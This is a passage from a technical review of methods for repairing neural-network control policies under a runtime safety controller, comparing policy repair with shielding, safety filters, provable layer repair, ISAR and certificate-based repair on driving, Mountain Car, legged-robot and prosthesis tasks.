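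## Does a repaired policy still need a shield, and how does repair compare with other methods?

Definition 3 requires the safety controller to accept the repaired policy's action in every state, but the algorithms accept a policy after only one batch of runs without interventions. A batch is 20 runs in Mountain Car and 10 in the driving experiment. Whether the policy still needs its safety controller depends on how strong the evidence from such a batch is.

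### What a clean batch proves

Let p be the chance that a run contains at least one intervention. If the runs are independent, the chance that none of n runs contains an intervention is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound on p, 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Ten clean runs are therefore compatible with interventions in up to 26% of runs, and 20 clean runs with up to 14%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 299 clean runs. A run in the driving experiment lasts about 12 seconds, so 299 runs would take about an hour of simulated time.

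If the ten driving runs are almost identical, they say little more than one, and one clean run gives a bound of 95%.

Stopping at the first clean batch weakens the evidence further, since an unsafe policy gets several chances to pass. Suppose retraining achieves nothing and every policy in the loop needs an intervention in 26% of its runs. A batch of ten runs then has about a 5% chance of being clean, but five batches have about a 23% chance of including at least one clean batch. Freezing the final policy and testing it on new runs would fix this. Zhou and colleagues ran the original Mountain Car policy 1,000 times to measure its speed. The same number of clean runs with the repaired policy would have put the bound at 0.3%.

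### Keeping or removing the safety controller

The safety controller intervenes only when it finds no safe way to continue after the policy's action, so a situation that triggers an intervention would probably lead to an accident without the controller. The bounds above are therefore also rough bounds on how often a run would break the safety rule if the policy ran alone. They are rough because the solver can miss a safe continuation and the model is approximate.

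The bounds also apply only to the conditions tested. The original driving policy might have passed any number of runs on a dry road, but it failed when the ice appeared.

An engineer who keeps the controller still has to simulate the policy several steps ahead at every time step, but the slow solver rarely runs. Removing the controller would avoid that simulation, but ten runs without a violation cannot rule out that the policy alone would break the safety rule in a quarter of its runs. That risk might be acceptable for a simulated car, but not for a real one. Zhou and colleagues aim to "reduce or even eliminate control switching", which a policy can achieve with the controller still in place, and they do not propose removing it.

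### Learning from a shield through rewards

Shielding usually begins earlier, while the policy is still learning. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) describe how engineers build a shield by first writing a model of the environment that keeps only the features relevant to safety. A program then computes the risk of each action in each state, defined as the chance of eventually reaching an unsafe state even if all later actions are as safe as possible. A pre-shield removes actions above a chosen risk before the agent picks one, while a post-shield replaces the agent's choice if it is too risky.

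The safety controller in policy repair works like a post-shield, except that it plans at runtime instead of looking up risks in a table. It also guards a policy that has finished its original training.

A shield can block an action without teaching the agent anything. According to Zhou and colleagues, the shielding method that Mohammed Alshiekh and co-authors published in 2018 also changes the rewards to encourage safe actions. The Neural Simplex Architecture, which Dung Phan and co-authors introduced in 2019, keeps training the network while the system runs and rewards it for safe actions. Policy repair instead trains the network to imitate the actions that the safety controller chose.

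Zhou and colleagues prefer imitation because choosing a reward is difficult and a bad choice often produces a poor or even incorrect policy. This objection to rewards is strong for their driving policy, which learned from a human and never had one. A designer would have to create a reward that covers speed, lane position and comfort, then decide how heavily to penalize interventions. The policy may drive faster even when that triggers interventions if the penalty is too small, or learn to stay parked if it is too large. The objection is much weaker for Mountain Car, where the policy already had a reward and would need only one more term. Imitation also involves similar choices, since minimally deviating repair has to weigh changes in steering against changes in acceleration.

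*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a better argument for imitation. When a shield overrides actions, many different unsafe proposals lead to the same replacement and the same next state, so a reinforcement learner gets little information about how to avoid the next override. An imitation learner gets a specific action to copy in the state where it failed. How useful it is to copy that action depends on the replacement, and Zhou and colleagues' solver accepts any safe action it finds.

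Cao and colleagues instead blend the policy's action with a safe one, giving the safe action more weight as the risk rises. The policy's output still affects the result during most interventions, and training can continue to improve it.

### Training a policy to work with its filter

Repair is meant to make the safety controller unnecessary most of the time. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead train a policy to work with a safety filter (another name for a shield) and keep the same filter after training.

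The researchers tested the idea on four-legged robots that play a touchdown game on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres. A robot wins by reaching its target line first and loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They first trained the filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the playing policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator that passed every action through the filter. The reward had no term for overrides, and training treated them as part of the environment's response to the policy's actions.

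In a simulated tournament against eight alternatives, this policy won 76.5% of its games and stayed safe in 90.0%. A policy trained without a filter but with a penalty for each violation won 52.8% and stayed safe in 75.9%. This result somewhat supports Zhou and colleagues' doubts about rewards.

Wu and colleagues also added the filter to four policies trained without it, which resembles pairing an unrepaired policy with a safety controller. The filter raised their safe rates by up to 22.4 percentage points, but their win rates changed by at most 7.4 points. In a version of the game with one attacker and one defender, three of the four won fewer games with the filter, and the win rate of the best of them dropped from 68.1% to 46.0%. The driving experiment showed a similar loss when the safety controller slowed the unrepaired policy to 1.2 m/s.

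Both studies therefore suggest that a policy performs better once it has adapted to its safety controller. Wu and colleagues trained with 8,192 parallel simulations and a reward for winning, whereas repair needs at most a few hundred runs and no reward. Repair is the practical choice for a finished driving policy whose makers kept neither a reward nor the original data.

Training with a filter also makes the policy dependent on it. Wu and colleagues do not report how their policy behaves without the filter, and the policy had little reason to learn to propose safe actions itself. The filter is also a neural network, so it can fail. Against a human opponent, the robot broke a safety rule in two of ten attacks and one of ten defences. But the filter is fast. It runs with the policy 50 times per second on a small Jetson Nano computer, while one call to Zhou and colleagues' solver takes 0.39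 s. Saving computing time would hardly be a reason to repair a policy that uses such a fast filter.

### Repairs that guarantee single outputs

Ordinary retraining lowers a network's average error but does not guarantee a safe output, even on its training examples. In the earlier single-weight example, the least-squares compromise of 0.325 led from position 0.8 to an unsafe state.

NNRepLayer, the method in *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, avoids this by treating safety as a hard constraint. It uses a solver to look for the weights of one layer that best fit the original training data while keeping the network's output within the rule for every example in the repair set. In the single-weight example, this constraint would keep the weight at or below 0.25. The solver also has to track whether each neuron is active, which makes the problem slow to solve.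 Repairs took from minutes to ten hours for layers of up to 256 neurons. Unlike policy repair, the method needs the original training data.

Its developers tested it on a network that controls the ankle of a lower-leg prosthesis. They compared it with retraining from scratch, fine-tuning (the closest of these methods to naive repair) and REASSURE, which Wenchao Li and Feisi Fu developed after the policy-repair paper. A network with ReLU activation divides its inputs into regions and computes a linear function in each. REASSURE adds a patch that corrects the output throughout the region containing a faulty input.

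The table shows the percentage of rule-breaking test examples that each method fixed and the percentage of previously safe examples that it broke.

| Rule for the ankle | NNRepLayer | Fine-tuning | Retraining | REASSURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle stays within fixed limits | 99 / 0.09 | 97 / 0.95 | 98 / 0.65 | 97 / 0 |
| Angle changes slowly | 98 / 0.19 | 88 / 2.47 | 98 / 0.28 | 19 / 85 |
| Ankle and thigh avoid a harmful combination | 93 / 0.11 | 72 / 0.27 | 76 / 0.12 | No solution |

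Fine-tuning does well on the simplest rule and much worse on the last one, so naive repair might also struggle with rules that forbid certain ankle positions depending on the thigh's position. The developers of a competing method reported REASSURE's poor results on the second rule, and those results come from a single task. REASSURE's guarantee covers every input in a repaired region, so it is broader than NNRepLayer's, which covers only the examples in the repair set.

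In 2022, Fu, Li and six co-authors followed REASSURE with REGLO, which provably repairs networks for global robustness. A network is globally robust if a small change to any input changes its output only slightly.

Such guarantees cover only the network, but safety over a whole trajectory also depends on the machine and its surroundings. A rule such as "the steering angle never exceeds 30 degrees" applies to each output separately, so it can be proved from the network alone. "The car returns to its lane within five seconds" depends on about 167 consecutive outputs, each of which affects the states the network receives later. Correcting one output can therefore lead the car into states where nobody has checked the network.

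Provable repair could still make whole trajectories safe if engineers knew a set of safe states the system can stay in forever, and which actions keep it there. Requiring the network to choose one of those actions in each of those states constrains only single outputs, and a network that provably meets this requirement never leaves the set. But such a set is hard to find for a complicated system.

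### Repairs that check whole runs

Other researchers judge a repair by the outcomes of entire runs. In *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, Pengyuan Lu and co-authors object that earlier repair methods, including Zhou and colleagues', can break behaviour that used to work. All runs depend on the same weights, so fixing one can make another fail. This happened with naive repair in the dry-road test. Minimally deviating repair reduces the risk, but it minimises the total deviation over a batch, which can be small even if one of the runs now fails.

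Lu and co-authors' method, ISAR (incremental simulated annealing repair), protects successful runs directly. It divides the possible starting states into small regions and uses a verifier to prove that every run from certain regions succeeds. It then randomly changes the weights to fix the failing regions one at a time, rejecting any change that makes a sampled run from a protected region fail. Each repaired region joins the protected ones.

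In one test, an underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds. ISAR repaired 81.4% of the failing regions and kept all 141 verified ones. The same search without protection repaired just as many but lost nine verified regions. On Mountain Car, ISAR repaired 123 regions, or 23.5% of the failing ones.

A region counts as repaired if 100 sampled runs from it succeed. After the underwater vehicle's controller was repaired, the verifier could confirm only 173 of the 2,000 regions, while another 1,661 had no failures in their samples. For most regions, then, the evidence is statistical: 100 successful runs show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3%. This is still stronger evidence than in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

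Lu and co-authors asked for Zhou and colleagues' code for a comparison but did not receive it before their submission deadline. The later journal version, *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2025), includes minimally deviating repair as a baseline. The paper reports that only ISAR repaired failures while keeping every verified guarantee, so minimally deviating repair either lost a guarantee or repaired nothing in at least one test.

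That result counts against the 2020 method, although it comes from a competitor and measures success rather than similarity. ISAR can completely change how a car drives as long as the car still succeeds, which could bother passengers. It also protects starting states only under the dynamics the engineer supplies. If the engineer had supplied only a model of the icy roundabout, ISAR could have produced the same fault on a dry road as naive repair did.

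Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, repair policies made of decision trees instead of neural networks. Each tree sorts the current state into a leaf that holds a score for every action, and the policy takes the action with the highest total score. They search for unsafe runs and find the decision in each that led from a state where safety was still certain to one where it wasn't. This is close to the condition under which Zhou and colleagues' safety controller intervenes. A solver then changes the leaf scores as little as possible so that the policy makes a different choice there. They repeat the search and repair until they find no new faults, then check the result with a verifier.

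The repair is precise because a state reaches only one leaf per tree, whereas any weight in a neural network may affect the output. The repair also carries over to similar states. In a car-following task, the original policy was unsafe from 22.4% of the tested starting states. Forbidding only the exact faulty decisions left that figure unchanged, but adjusting the leaves reduced it to zero. The verifier proved the final policy safe in six benchmark problems and ran out of time or memory in many others.

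But small changes did not always preserve performance. In one block-stacking problem, the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 91.8% to 37.3% because the repaired policy began going in circles. Zhou and colleagues' second method also assumes that a policy close to the original will perform well.

All of these methods for whole runs need a model of the system, at least for verification. The method in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) needs only a way to run the system, with no backup controller. It trains a second network, called a certificate, alongside the policy. For safety, the certificate is a function B that should be at least zero in every starting state and negative in every unsafe one. While B is at least zero, the sum of B and its rate of change must also be at least zero. B can then fall towards zero but never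 below it, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

A monitor checks these conditions as the system runs. If B falls from 0.50 to 0.48 in 0.03 s, its rate of change is about −0.67 per second. Adding 0.50 gives −0.17, so the monitor issues a warning although the state is still safe. A second monitor estimates the time left before a violation. The warnings supply new training data for both the policy and the certificate, and training and monitoring repeat until the monitor finds no more violations.

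Yu and colleagues report that this improved the safety of learned policies on two control tasks. The method would suit a machine for which nobody can build Zhou and colleagues' safety controller, but it provides no replacement action while the machine runs. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee correctness without knowing the dynamics. As with naive repair, the loop ends when a finite set of runs produces no warnings, so the number of runs limits the evidence for safety.
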